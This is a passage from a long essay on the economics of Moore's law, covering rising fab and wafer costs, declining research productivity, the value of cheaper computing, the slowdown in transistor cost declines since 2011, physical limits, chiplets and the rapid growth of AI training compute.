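Moore's explanation in 2003 was that lithography tools had become more productive as they became more expensive. Chip History's *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003), a paper on a chip industry history website, went further, arguing that the economics behind expensive fabs had made transistors cheaper. This is plausible if the extra money bought machines that made more working transistors per dollar, but it does not mean that spending more on a fab generally lowers costs.

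The levelling off was temporary. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, Hutcheson looked back after 21 years on an article he and his father had written for *Scientific American* in January 1996. Intel was then building fabs for $1.1 billion and $1.3 billion. By about 2017 companies were spending ten times as much, and Hutcheson still saw no economic barrier. A tenfold rise in 21 years is a doubling every 6.3 years, without adjusting for inflation, and it meant that the $10 billion fab arrived roughly a decade later than expected.

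Hutcheson put his own record on Moore's law at 38 to 0. That total leaves out the forecast he gave the reporter Ross in early 1996, that the law would end by about 2003. He was also arguing publicly at the time that it would continue. Hutcheson knew fab costs as well as almost anyone, so his example is a reason to be cautious about any predicted end date.

### More research for each doubling

Factories were only part of the bill. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured how much research each doubling required. They started from a simple relation:

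growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

The growth rate is Moore's law itself, a steady 35 percent a year, which doubles the number of transistors on a chip every two years. The estimate for the number of researchers is the combined research spending of chipmakers and equipment makers divided by the wage of highly skilled workers. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, so higher salaries do not count as more research.

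By this measure, research effort grew 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Transistor counts kept growing at the same rate, so by 2014 each researcher contributed an eighteenth as much to that growth. Research productivity had fallen by about 6.8 percent a year, and the industry had to double its research effort about every ten years to keep the same pace. If it had had only as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, transistor counts would have grown about 2 percent a year and taken some 36 years to double.

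The measure may overstate the fall in research productivity. Companies also spent research money on goals other than density, such as circuit design and lower power, so the effort devoted to density may have grown more slowly than total research effort. Competing companies may have duplicated one another's work. However, transistor counts on actual products did not always double every two years, and if their growth slowed, productivity fell by even more than Bloom and his co-authors calculated.

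Measured by transistors added, researchers were achieving more over time, because a doubling in 2014 added vastly more transistors than a doubling in 1971. But the forecasts of machine intelligence relied on a constant percentage rate of growth, so the decline in research productivity matters for them. Moravec's and Bostrom's extrapolations implicitly assumed that the industry would keep finding more researchers and the money to pay them. It could for several decades, because its sales were growing quickly. Moore reported in 2003 that revenue had risen 80-fold in 35 years, before adjusting for inflation.

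The accumulated research also made silicon hard to replace, which bears on Kurzweil's expectation that a new technology would take over when chips reached their limits. Moore estimated in 2003 that silicon technology had taken well over $100 billion of research and development. A rival would have to match it more or less in one step. He recalled that chips had struggled to replace magnetic cores, the earlier form of computer memory, even though the core industry had never invested on that scale.

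Some people hoped that a new technology would make expensive fabs unnecessary. Fixmer warned in 2002 that by the middle of the next decade a fab could cost more than the capital of even the largest chipmakers, and suggested molecular transistors as an alternative. These would assemble themselves through chemical reactions, so critical parts of a chip could form in a beaker. He thought they might make chips a million times as dense within 15 years, with enough computing power for speech, perception and decisions approaching human intelligence. His main example was a molecular transistor that Hendrik Schön and Zhenan Bao of Bell Labs had announced in October 2001. Five months after Fixmer's article appeared, an investigation commissioned by Bell Labs found that Schön had fabricated data, and *Nature* later retracted the molecular transistor paper.

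## 1987 to 2022: what cheaper computing was worth to society

Ross's *Forbes* article on Moore's second law covered the cost of fabs. Whether the chip industry earns that money back depends on what people can do with cheaper computing, and the same is now true of companies building AI data centres.

### How much more people buy when prices fall

In the early 1960s, Fairchild tried to sell an aerospace company a flip-flop on a single chip. The company used 16 kinds of flip-flop, had an expert on each, and found dozens of ways Fairchild's was worse. In a 1997 keynote, Moore recalled that customers changed their minds when Noyce offered them complete circuits for less than the separate parts would cost.

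By 1997 the industry was making almost 10¹⁷ transistors a year, about one for every ant on Earth. Over about thirty years, the price of a transistor had fallen nearly a million-fold and output had risen about 100 million-fold. Moore said this growth had required "a phenomenally elastic market".

Elasticity is the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If it has a constant value *e*, then:

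quantity ∝ 1 / price^*e*

revenue = price × quantity ∝ price^(1 − *e*)

Suppose a company sells a million chips at $10 each and then halves the price. Its revenue rises from $10 million to $14 million if it now sells 2.8 million chips, but falls to $7 million if it sells only 1.4 million. Repeated price cuts magnify the difference.

| Elasticity | Quantity when the price halves | Revenue when the price halves | Revenue after ten halvings |
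|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 0.7 times | 1/32 |
| 1 | 2 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 1.4 times | 32 times |

Moore's second law makes the condition stricter. If transistor prices halve every two years and the cost of a fab doubles every four, revenue has to double every four years to pay for the same number of fabs, which requires an elasticity of 1.5. If elasticity is between 1 and 1.5, revenue grows, but the industry can afford fewer leading fabs over time.

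Moore's 1997 figures imply an elasticity of about 1.4, and those he gave in 2003 imply about 1.3. Hutcheson's figures for 1995 to 2002, when revenue shrank, imply slightly less than one. These values are rough because incomes also grew and inventors found new uses for chips, which would have raised sales even at constant prices. *Physical Limits of Computing* describes a feedback loop in which cheaper computing opens up new applications and helps the economy grow, and both increase demand for computing.

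### Claasen's logarithmic law

In 1999 Theo Claasen, chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors, proposed that the usefulness of a technology grows only as the logarithm of its technical power:

usefulness = *a* × log₂(technology) + a constant

Each doubling then adds the same amount, *a*, to usefulness. Moore's law, with its regular doublings, produces steady improvement and no acceleration.

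In *High speed*, a paper for a chip designers' conference, Claasen (1999) criticised the habit of judging chips by clock speed and called the computational power of silicon "mainly an intuitive notion". He asked what an average consumer would gain from endless increases in power, and whether exponential change would overwhelm people. The abstract includes no measurements of usefulness.

Elektor's *How can a society survive twenty-five years of exponential technology growth?* supports the same idea with a comparison. A horse cart covers thirty kilometres in a day, an early car in an hour and a supersonic aircraft in a minute. That thousandfold gain took centuries, whereas information technology improved as much in ten to fifteen years, and people absorbed the change easily. The article concludes that they must perceive the progress as linear. The argument rests on a general impression, and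 people might also have coped easily because they used little of the extra power.

Later illustrations have the same weakness. Groeneveld (2023), in *Astronomical Scaling*, put the progress of Apple's phone chips since 2010 at 50-fold and drew a curve relating transistors to a phone's usefulness, without measuring usefulness. Others have said that a computer with 128 megabytes of memory needs 16,384 megabytes to become twice as useful, because that doubles the logarithm of the number of megabytes. But when the same memory is counted in bytes, the logarithm rises by only about a quarter. The law can imply that successive doublings are worth the same amount, but it can't determine when something becomes "twice as useful".

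Claasen's law also implies that spending on transistors stays the same however cheap they become. If *n* transistors are worth *a* × ln(*n*) to a buyer, one more is worth about *a*/*n*. The buyer keeps buying until this equals the price, so price times *n* always equals *a*, and demand has an elasticity of exactly one. But chip revenue grew by about 20 percent a year for thirty years, so either usefulness grew faster than the logarithm, or *a* kept rising as more people bought computers and found new uses for them. Moore attributed the growth to the development of new applications.

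In *Classen's law*, Swan (2009) used the law to argue against a technological singularity, a hypothetical period of runaway progress. For usefulness to grow exponentially, technology would have to grow at a double exponential rate. If hardware doubles every two years in one decade, it would have to double every year in the next and every six months in the one after for each decade to add twice as much usefulness as the last. Swan thought this unlikely, given how hard the industry was working to keep Moore's law going. His conclusion depends on usefulness growing logarithmically for every use of computing, including uses nobody has found yet.

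### Looking for computers in the productivity statistics

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American companies had been buying computers for decades, but output per hour of work was growing more slowly than before the 1970s.

Chip manufacturing was still a very small part of the American economy, at 0.13 percent of GDP in 1975, 0.26 percent in 1985 and 0.77 percent in 1997 (Flamm 2004, *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends*). When a product's price falls, buyers' savings as a share of GDP are roughly the product's share of GDP times the percentage fall. At the 1985 share, a 30 percent fall in chip prices would have saved buyers about 0.08 percent of GDP in a year, which is hard to detect in national statistics. At the 1997 share, a 60 percent fall would have saved almost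 0.5 percent.

Productivity growth recovered in the second half of the 1990s. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), Bill Spencer of the chip research consortium International SEMATECH proposed that semiconductors were the main cause of the recent surge in economic growth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites studies that credit information technology as a whole with nearly all the late-1990s improvement in total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labour and capital cannot explain. Another study it cites credits information technology with more than a third of all productivity improvement since 1974.

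How much of this came from better chips is less certain. Kenneth Flamm said in a workshop talk published by the National Academies that the answer depends on chips' share of a computer's value. Better chips account for about half of the improvement in computers if that share is 15 to 20 percent, and nearly all of it if the share is 40 percent. The American national accounts had no good figure for this share.

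Economists also had trouble measuring the price of a chip. A new processor may cost as much as last year's and do twice the work, so a simple average price misses the improvement in performance. To account for it, statisticians can use a hedonic index. They estimate what buyers pay for each feature, such as speed, and then calculate what a fixed set of features would have cost each year. Between February 1996 and February 1998, Flamm's index for microprocessors fell by 62 percent a year, while the official producer price index fell by 46 percent a year. At those rates, the official index would put the price about twice as high as Flamm's after two years.

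Flamm also showed which assumptions are needed to calculate a price decline from Moore's law. If a chip holds four times as many components every three years, has twice the area, and costs the same per unit of area, the cost per component halves every three years, or falls 21 percent a year. Quality-adjusted prices for memory chips and microprocessors fell faster, by about 30 percent a year from 1974 to 1995.

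Flamm estimated that one year of improvement at the older, slower rate brought a permanent total benefit worth about 0.16 percent of GDP. Compounded over twenty years, the benefit came to about 5 percent of GDP. Thirty years would give about 20 percent, though he said this required "a lot of brave assumptions". By comparison, economic historians put the benefit of American railways at about 4 percent after thirty years of building and more than 10 percent after sixty.

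These sums may miss part of the effect. Soft Machines' *Economics after Moore's Law* argues that computing must have benefited other industries more than its own, but that Solow's theory of growth cannot represent technologies that advance at very different rates. The economist Nicholas Oulton used a two-sector model in which the rest of the economy gains by buying cheaper computing equipment. The essay describes this model as an improvement, but still incomplete.

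Solow's puzzle weakened considerably once chips became a larger share of the economy. But national statistics cannot show how another tenfold increase in computing would affect any particular task.

### Five uses of computing power

Neil Thompson, the MIT researcher who led the 2022 study (and not the Ken Thompson who built Belle), examined individual tasks instead. He told Zewe (2022), in *Q&A*, that spending is a poor measure of computing because it only partly reflects the value of what was bought. His group recorded the computing power itself and compared it with how well each system performed:

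outcome = constant + *b* × log₁₀(computing power)

Here *b* is the change in the outcome when computing power rises tenfold.

| Task | Measure of computing power | Outcome | Data points | Change for ten times the computing | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Positions examined per second | Elo rating | 31 | +242 points | 88% |
| Go | Operations per second | Elo rating | 104 | +246 points | 49% |
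| Weather | Power of the US weather agency's computers | Temperature error, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18 to 22 | −0.30 to −0.36 °F | 73 to 94% |
| Protein folding | Processors × speed × running time | Match to the real structure, 0 to 100 | 5 | +6.7 points | 87% |
| Oil exploration | Power of BP's computers | Success rate of exploratory offshore wells | 33 | +43 percentage points | 85% |

Elo is the rating system used in chess. The chess data run from 1957 to 2019, and the Go data start in 1990 because earlier programmers rarely reported their hardware. The average error of a three-day temperature forecast fell from 5.8 °F in 1972 to 3.0 °F in 2017.

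The last two rows rest on much weaker data. Thompson and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers on protein folding and could extract computing figures for only five systems. They had planned to study four oil companies but ended up with only BP. Two of the others had too few data points, and they distrusted Chevron's records, in which the success rate often jumped between 0 and 100 percent from one year to the next. Drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites, so they removed this trend before measuring the effect of computing. They estimated that BP's success rate would fall by 14 percentage points a year if its computers stayed the same. At that pace, a success rate of 100 percent would fall to zero in about seven years, which is hard to believe.

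The study's best-known finding, that computing power explains 49 to 94 percent of the improvement, comes from the last column. Here "explains" means that a line fitted to computing power can reproduce that share of the variation in outcomes. Programmers were also improving their methods during those decades, and the percentages include any gains from better methods that rose along with computing power. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the figure implicitly includes the changes in algorithms needed to use the extra power.

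Chess shows how large that hidden part can be. The fit attributes only 12 percent of the variation to factors other than computing power. Yet Thompson and colleagues cite a test suggesting that a modern chess program running on a 1994 personal computer would have played at Kasparov's level. Deep Blue reached that level years later, with vastly more hardware.

There is also a more basic problem. Two quantities that both rise for decades will be strongly correlated even if neither affects the other. Thompson and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using changes from one observation to the next. If computing drives performance, a larger jump in computing should bring a larger jump in performance. The relationship became much weaker for most tasks:

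- In chess, the gain from ten times the computing fell to 93 points, and computing explained 3 percent of the variation.
- In Go, the gain was still 209 points, but computing explained 24 percent.
- For BP, the gain halved to 22 percentage points, and computing explained 18 percent.
- In weather forecasting, the effect was statistically significant only for forecasts three days ahead.

The relationship remained strong for protein folding, but there were only four changes to compare. The test is harsh because it counts only immediate effects, and programmers may need years to make full use of a new machine.

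Thompson and colleagues base their claim of causation mainly on experiments by the people who use the computers. Before buying a machine twice as fast, the weather agency can run its model for two hours instead of one and check whether the forecast improves. Chess programmers had done much the same when they played Belle against itself with the program fixed. Belle gained about 100 points per doubling of computing power, more than the 73 that Thompson and colleagues' estimate implies.

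The protein-folding experiment suggests the opposite. Rosetta@home applied more computing to each protein without changing its method. Thompson and colleagues describe the gains from ten times the computing as 3 to 8 percent, but their regression gives 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than one point out of 100. Across different systems, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 6.7 points. If the regression figures are right, most of that gain came from better methods, some of which needed the extra computing to work.

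More computing power therefore improves results in these fields, but the 49 to 94 percent range overstates the effect of hardware alone. The five tasks are also probably not typical, because people were already buying supercomputers for most of them.

### Do the results fit Claasen's law?

Thompson and colleagues fitted an equation of the same form as Claasen's, and it describes the data fairly well. They also tried a power law, in which the outcome is proportional to computing power raised to a fixed exponent. The logarithm fitted chess better, the power law fitted Go better, and the two fitted protein folding and the weather about equally well. The exponents were only 0.02 to 0.11, and a power law with such a small exponent looks much like a logarithm. With an exponent of 0.05, the value for chess and Go, doubling the rating takes about a million times as much computing.

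These results support Claasen's claim that steady gains require exponential growth in computing. They do not test whether *usefulness* is logarithmic, because ratings and temperature errors don't measure value, and the choice of scale can change the answer. Elo ratings are logarithmic. Every 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a gain of 242 points multiplies them by four. Measured by odds instead of rating, chess programs improved roughly as computing power raised to the exponent 0.6, far faster than logarithmically.

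The value of a gain also depends on the user. Thompson and colleagues cite an average cost of $650 million for an offshore well, so an oil company that avoids one dry hole can pay for a very large computer. Exponential spending can make sense for a while if each step brings a benefit of that size. But if each step costs ten times as much as the last and brings the same benefit, the cost soon exceeds the benefit.

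Moore's law postponed that point by making each step cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a fixed budget buys ten times as much computing after 6.6 years, and the three-day forecast improves by one degree Fahrenheit in about twenty years. If the price halves every four years, the same improvement takes about forty years. To get it in twenty years, the weather agency would have to spend about 30 times as much on computing.

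## 2011 to 2026: transistors stop getting cheaper

The price of computing depends partly on the price of transistors. Until about 2011, transistors became around 30 percent cheaper with each new generation of chips. That year the Taiwanese company TSMC, now the largest foundry, began making 28 nm chips. Since then, transistor prices have fallen much more slowly, and by some estimates they have stopped falling.

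Zvi Or-Bach, head of the chip company MonolithIC 3D, argued in 2014 that the cost per transistor had stopped falling at 28 nm. The Tom's Hardware article *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reports that Milind Shah of Google later reached the same conclusion. Shah compared the cost of 100 million transistors in each generation with the cost at 28 nm and found that it had stayed flat or risen.

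### Wafer prices and transistor costs

Foundries charge their customers by the wafer, so a chip designer can work out the manufacturing cost of a transistor as follows:

cost per transistor = price of a wafer / working transistors on the wafer

TSMC negotiates its prices privately, and the published figures are estimates by journalists and analysts. The table combines estimates collected in HWCooling's *TSMC's 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive* with production dates from TSMC. All prices are per 300-millimetre wafer.

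| Process | Start of production | Estimated price of a wafer |
|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 2011 | $3,000 (in 2014) |
| 7 nm | 2018 | $10,000 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | $16,000 |
| 3 nm | 2022 | $18,000 to $20,000 |
| 2 nm | Late 2025 | $30,000 |

Going from $20,000 to $30,000 per wafer is a 50 percent increase. According to TSMC figures compiled by Tom's Hardware, the same area holds 15 percent more transistors for a typical mix of circuits, and up to 20 percent more for logic alone. If the same share of chips works, each transistor costs 30 percent more in the typical mix (1.5 / 1.15 = 1.30) and at least 25 percent more for logic alone. Even if density rose 23 percent, each transistor would cost 22 percent more.

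The $30,000 figure is disputed. An earlier projection was $25,000. PhoneArena relays reports that 2 nm wafers cost only 10 to 20 percent more than 3 nm ones, either because 2 nm wafers are cheaper than expected or because 3 nm wafers had already reached $25,000 to $27,000. The result depends heavily on which wafer prices are used.

| Rise in wafer price from 3 nm to 2 nm | Cost per transistor if density rises 15% | If density rises 20% |
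|---|---|---|
| 50% | +30% | +25% |
| 25% | +9% | +4% |
| 20% | +4% | unchanged |
| 10% | −4% | −8% |

None of these estimates comes close to the old 30 percent fall.

Yield, the share of chips that work, adds more uncertainty. Tom's Hardware's *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab* calculates that a wafer has room for 586 phone processors of 105 square millimetres each. If 85 percent of them work, each costs $40 on a $20,000 wafer and $60 on a $30,000 one. The research firm International Business Strategies (IBS) estimated $50 and $85, which for a chip of that size would mean yields of only 68 and 60 percent. IBS made its estimate before 2 nm production began, and TSMC has since reported that 2 nm yields are improving faster than 3 nm yields did, according to TechNode (2026).

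Over a longer period, the same wafer prices suggest that transistor costs fell slowly, whereas Shah found no decline. Shah may have assumed different prices or a different mix of circuits. Nvidia's largest gaming chip of 2015, a 28 nm design, had 8 billion transistors on 601 square millimetres. Its 2022 counterpart, which used a version of the 5 nm process, had 76 billion on almost the same area. Density rose about 9.4-fold and the estimated wafer price 5.3-fold, so at equal yields the cost per transistor fell by about 43 percent in seven years. At the old rate of 30 percent every two years, it would have fallen by about 70 percent. Even at the rate these more favourable figures imply, the cost would take over eight years to halve, compared with the 17 months that Mack estimated for the previous half century.

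These sums leave out the cost of designing the chip, which HWCooling puts at up to $725 million for a 2 nm product, or $725 a chip for a company that sells a million. Companies with modest sales therefore have good reason to stay on older processes. Eben Upton, who leads the company behind the inexpensive Raspberry Pi computer, told Tom's Hardware in 2019 that 28 nm still had the lowest cost per transistor.

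Wafer prices also include the foundry's profit, and they can rise without any change in technology. Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* that TSMC planned to charge 5 to 10 percent more for advanced processes in 2027, with a further 10 to 15 percent on capacity beyond a customer's original order. By November, foundries were telling chip designers to expect increases of 10 to more than 20 percent, according to TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026). A wafer made with an existing process holds as many transistors as before, so a 10 percent price increase makes each transistor 10 percent more expensive. The research firm TrendForce attributes the increases to higher manufacturing costs and a shortage of capacity caused by demand for AI. Foundries might reverse the part of the increase caused by the shortage if demand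 weakened.

### The second law since 2011

IBS estimated that a fab processing 50,000 wafers a month costs about $28 billion at 2 nm, compared with $20 billion at 3 nm. Design And Reuse's *TSMC's 3nm Fab Could Cost $20 Billion* reports that Morris Chang, then TSMC's chairman, also mentioned $20 billion before the company built its 3 nm plant. *The end of automatic cost decline*, by the consultancy Simon-Kucher, gives a lower range of $15 billion to $20 billion for an advanced fab.

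All of these figures are far below what Moore's second law predicts. If the $1.5 billion fab of 1995 had doubled in price every four years, its successor in 2025 would have cost about $270 billion. A price of $28 billion means a doubling every seven years, before adjusting for inflation. The price rose 40 percent in about three years between 3 nm and 2 nm, which implies a doubling every six years.

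Much of the increase in fab costs since the 1990s also paid for extra capacity. The fab in Moore's example processed 5,000 wafers a week. The 2 nm fab processes more than twice as many, and each wafer has 2.25 times the area. Building a fab to process the same area of silicon per month therefore costs less than four times what it did thirty years ago.

The price of the fab explains only about a quarter of the reported $10,000 jump in wafer prices. The plant makes 3 million wafers over five years at full capacity, so its price adds about $9,300 to the cost of each wafer at 2 nm and $6,700 at 3 nm, a difference of roughly $2,700. Extra processing steps, research and profit would have to account for the rest of the increase, unless the $30,000 estimate is too high.

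Lithography machines remain the most visible expense. Moore's machine of 1996 cost $7 million, and an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine now costs about $220 million, according to Simon-Kucher. The newest type, High-NA, costs more than $350 million, according to Leong's *ASML, TSMC, And Samsung Team Up To Solve Next-Gen Chip Bottleneck* (2026). *Report Shows Traditional Competition Metrics Misguided for Semiconductor Industry* (2025), from the law and economics research centre ICLE, says a High-NA machine can cost more than $400 million.

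NA stands for numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the machine's mirrors collect. It determines the finest pattern the machine can print:

smallest feature = *k* × wavelength / NA

Here *k* depends on the printing method. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. The new High-NA machines raise the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55, which makes the smallest feature 40 percent smaller. A chipmaker can also get finer patterns from an ordinary EUV machine by printing one layer in several passes, so buying a High-NA machine pays off only if one expensive pass costs less than several cheaper ones.

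That comparison now matters more than whether the optics work. Huang (2026) reported in *High NA EUV chips near production, but economics will be the pacemaker* that ten High-NA machines were running at four customers in September 2026. Intel adopted them first. Samsung plans to use them for memory chips by 2028, and TSMC will wait until 2030.

High-NA machines using the industry's standard 6-inch masks print only half the usual area in one exposure, which makes very large chips harder to produce. ASML, the Dutch company that builds the machines, agreed with Intel, TSMC and Samsung in September 2026 to move to 12-inch masks. Only TSMC gave a schedule (Chen, 2026, *ASML lines up Intel, TSMC and Samsung behind 12-inch masks*). TSMC expects a pilot line by 2031 and full readiness by 2033 (Huang, 2026, *TSMC, ASML's 2031 photomask target*).

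By Simon-Kucher's count, about a dozen companies made leading-edge chips in 2000, six in 2010 and three in 2026. The remaining three are Intel, TSMC and Samsung. Liang, in *Intel and Samsung advance 2nm GAA*, described TSMC as the only outside supplier at 2 nm for designers without fabs, because Intel and Samsung had lower yields.

Around 1980, competition from Japan kept new generations of memory chips on schedule and pushed prices down. Today, a designer who needs 2 nm chips can hardly threaten to switch suppliers. ICLE regards large profits at the leading edge as a temporary reward that pays for the next generation, and points out that TSMC has typically spent 40 to 60 percent of its revenue on capital and research. This is a reasonable defence of high profits, but buyers still do not get cheaper wafers.

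### How close chips are to physical limits

Costs began to rise while transistors were still much larger than atoms. In a 2 nm process, neighbouring gates are nearly 50 nanometres apart, or about 90 repeats of silicon's crystal pattern, and each gate is roughly 12 to 15 nanometres long. If gates were only around 5 nanometres long, many electrons would tunnel from source to drain even with the transistor switched off, so gates can shrink by perhaps another factor of two or three. Some layers have much less room to shrink, because the silicon sheets that carry the current are already only about 5 nanometres thick and parts of the insulation are a few atoms thick.

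Chips are much closer to the limit on leakage, the problem that ended Dennard scaling. At room temperature, changing a transistor's leakage current tenfold requires changing its gate voltage by at least 60 millivolts. Good modern transistors need about 70, so a better gate can reduce this only slightly. Supply voltages have therefore stayed near 0.7 volts. Transistors that work on a different principle could get below 60 millivolts, but none has replaced the ordinary kind in processors.

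Heat is a more distant limit. Nvidia's B200, an AI processor from 2024, draws about 1,000 watts over some 16 square centimetres of silicon, or around 60 watts per square centimetre. In 1981 David Tuckerman and Fabian Pease at Stanford removed 790 watts per square centimetre by pumping water through tiny channels in a piece of silicon. Manufacturers are still far below that figure, but few buyers want water channels inside their chips, and every extra watt adds to the electricity bill.

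Shrinking already makes a chip's wiring perform worse. An electron in copper travels about 40 nanometres on average before it scatters. The narrowest wires on a modern chip are little more than a quarter of that width, so electrons keep hitting the sides and the copper conducts worse than in a thicker wire. As the wires shrink further, their resistance rises faster than the simple scaling rules predict. This slows signals, and more of the supply voltage is lost before it reaches the transistors.

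The most fundamental limit is also the most distant. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM showed that erasing one bit of information has to release a minimum amount of heat:

minimum energy = *k* × *T* × ln 2

In this formula *k* is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and *T* is the absolute temperature. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules for each bit erased. At its advertised peak speed on 16-bit numbers, the B200 uses about 4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each operation, about 150 million times as much. But one operation involves many bits, and if it erases a few thousand of them, it uses several tens of thousands of times the minimum for those erasures.

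If efficiency kept doubling every 2.4 years, as it recently did in AI supercomputers, closing a 50,000-fold gap to Landauer's limit would take about 37 years. Engineers will probably have to stop well short of the limit, because a bit stored with so little energy would often flip by accident, and charging the wires takes energy too. The limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erased any could in principle go below it, but nobody has built a practical processor that way.

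### What chipmakers do besides shrinking

Engineers first changed the shape of the transistor. From 2011, manufacturers replaced the flat channel with an upright fin that has the gate on three sides. A gate-all-around transistor replaces the fin with a stack of thin horizontal sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. This gives the gate more control over the current and reduces leakage. TSMC adopted the design at 2 nm, where chips run 10 to 15 percent faster than at 3 nm on the same power, or use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed. Those gains are larger than most of the density figures and help explain why customers accept more expensive transistors.

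The next change, in TSMC's A16 process, is to move the power wires to the back of the wafer. Chips have traditionally carried power and signals in layers above the transistors, where they compete for space. TSMC expects the move to leave more room for signals, reduce the voltage lost in the wires and make chips 8 to 10 percent faster than its improved 2 nm process at the same power. Density rises by only 7 to 10 percent. If an A16 wafer costs $45,000, as press reports collected by HWCooling suggest, and a 2 nm wafer costs $30,000, each transistor will cost 36 to 40 percent more.

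Chiplets lower the cost by reducing the silicon lost to defects. A designer divides a large chip into several smaller pieces, and the manufacturer joins them in one package. Suppose that defects are scattered at random, averaging one per 10 square centimetres, and that any defect ruins a chip. Then 45 percent of chips measuring 8 square centimetres work (e^(−0.8)), compared with 82 percent of chiplets measuring 2 square centimetres (e^(−0.2)). If the manufacturer tests the chiplets first and joins four good ones, it uses 45 percent less silicon for each working product.

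The pieces can also come from different processes. Memory and the circuits that communicate with other chips shrink much less than logic does, so a designer can leave them on an older, cheaper process. AMD's server processors and Intel's Meteor Lake laptop processors both do this. But Tom's Hardware notes that signals between chiplets use extra power, which matters in a phone, and that the packaging is expensive and in short supply.

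Packages are growing quickly. Their size is usually given in reticles. One reticle is the largest area that a standard lithography machine can print at once, about 8.6 square centimetres. In its announcement *TSMC Debuts A13 Technology at 2026 North America Technology Symposium*, TSMC (2026) said it was making 5.5-reticle packages and planned a 14-reticle one for 2028, with room for about ten large processors and twenty stacks of memory. It also plans to stack its most advanced chips directly on top of each other from 2029. Stacking shortens the connections, but heat from the lower chip has to escape through or around the upper one.

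Larger packages add transistors by using more silicon, as larger chips did in the first factor of Moore's 1975 analysis. They do little to lower the cost per transistor, since a package with 2.5 times as much advanced silicon needs about 2.5 times as many wafers.

The company's roadmap for the rest of the decade combines all these methods:

| Process | Planned production | Main change |
|---|---|---|
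| A16 | 2027 | Power from the back; 7 to 10% denser than improved 2 nm |
| A14 | 2028 | A full new generation with smaller dimensions |
| N2U | 2028 | Refined 2 nm; logic 2 to 3% denser |
| A13 | 2029 | Shrunken A14; designs take up 6% less area |
| A12 | 2029 | A14 with power from the back |

TSMC had planned to have A16 ready in 2026, but TrendForce's *TSMC Latest Roadmap* (2026) reports that volume production has slipped to 2027. It also reports that TSMC will make A12 and A13 without High-NA machines. Even if TSMC meets its dates, several of these steps are very small by historical standards. If density rises 15 percent every two to three years, as it did from 3 nm to 2 nm, it takes 10 to 15 years to double.

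### Is Moore's law dead?

In September 2022 Nvidia's Jensen Huang said Moore's law was dead, citing the rising price of wafers. Within a week Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, replied that it was alive. Gelsinger was counting transistors in a package, which he expected to rise from about 100 billion to a trillion by 2030. That would be a doubling every 2.4 years, not far from Moore's rate, and it could happen even if the cost per transistor rose. Both men also had a commercial interest in their positions, since Nvidia had just raised the prices of its graphics cards and Intel was trying to attract customers to its fabs.

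Nvidia's own processors can support either position. The H100 of 2022 had 80 billion transistors on one piece of silicon, and the B200 of 2024 had 208 billion on two. The count per package grew at a rate that doubles it about every 17 months, while the count per piece of silicon grew by 30 percent in two years, a rate at which doubling takes more than five years.

In *Moore's Law broken?*, Hutcheson, who had defended the law for decades, agrees that it is broken, at least in its classic form. He looks at the number of transistors per area and the cost of each transistor. He recalls that in the 1990s Moore expected the law to fail if the cost of a given area of silicon rose by more than 30 percent. With density doubling, a 30 percent rise would still have made transistors 35 percent cheaper. Density now grows far more slowly, so a much smaller rise would cancel the saving.

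Part of his argument depends on inflation. Inflation of 4 percent a year raises prices by 8.2 percent in two years, which would outweigh a 7 percent gain in density. But transistors would then become more expensive only in current dollars. If wafer prices rose no faster than inflation, the real cost per transistor would still fall by more than 6 percent. His case is stronger where growing manufacturing complexity makes wafers more expensive, as he expects it to.

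Simon-Kucher is between the two camps. It argues that computing is still improving as Moore predicted, through chiplets and better software, but that costs no longer fall automatically. The firm advises chip companies on pricing and wants them to charge for performance, so it has an interest in persuading customers not to expect discounts. It also uses "Moore's law" to refer to computing power, the meaning Tuomi objected to most.

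Moore's 1965 version concerned the number of components per chip that minimizes the cost of each component. By that definition the law has failed or nearly failed, because moving to a denser process no longer reliably lowers the cost of a component. The number of transistors per package keeps rising mainly because customers are willing to buy more silicon.

Hutcheson was puzzled that designers keep moving to new processes anyway. One reason may be that silicon is a small part of the price of some chips. A $30,000 wafer has room for about 60 chips of the largest size, so the silicon in each costs around $500 before accounting for defects, while a leading AI processor sells for tens of thousands of dollars. A buyer at that price will pay a few hundred dollars more for a faster chip that uses less electricity. The decision is harder for a phone maker whose processor goes from $40 to $60.

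## 2012 to 2026: computing for AI grows faster than Moore's law

Transistors almost stopped getting cheaper after 2011, but over much the same period the computation used to train AI models grew faster than ever before. AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, took about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations to train. Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. That is a billion times as many, or 30 doublings in less than 13 years. Doubling every two years would have multiplied the number of operations by about 84.

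### Why graphics processors suited neural networks

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, and adds up the results. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units needs a million multiplications, and all the units in the layer can compute at the same time. To train the network, a program feeds it examples, measures the error in its output, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed, and adjusts the weights slightly.

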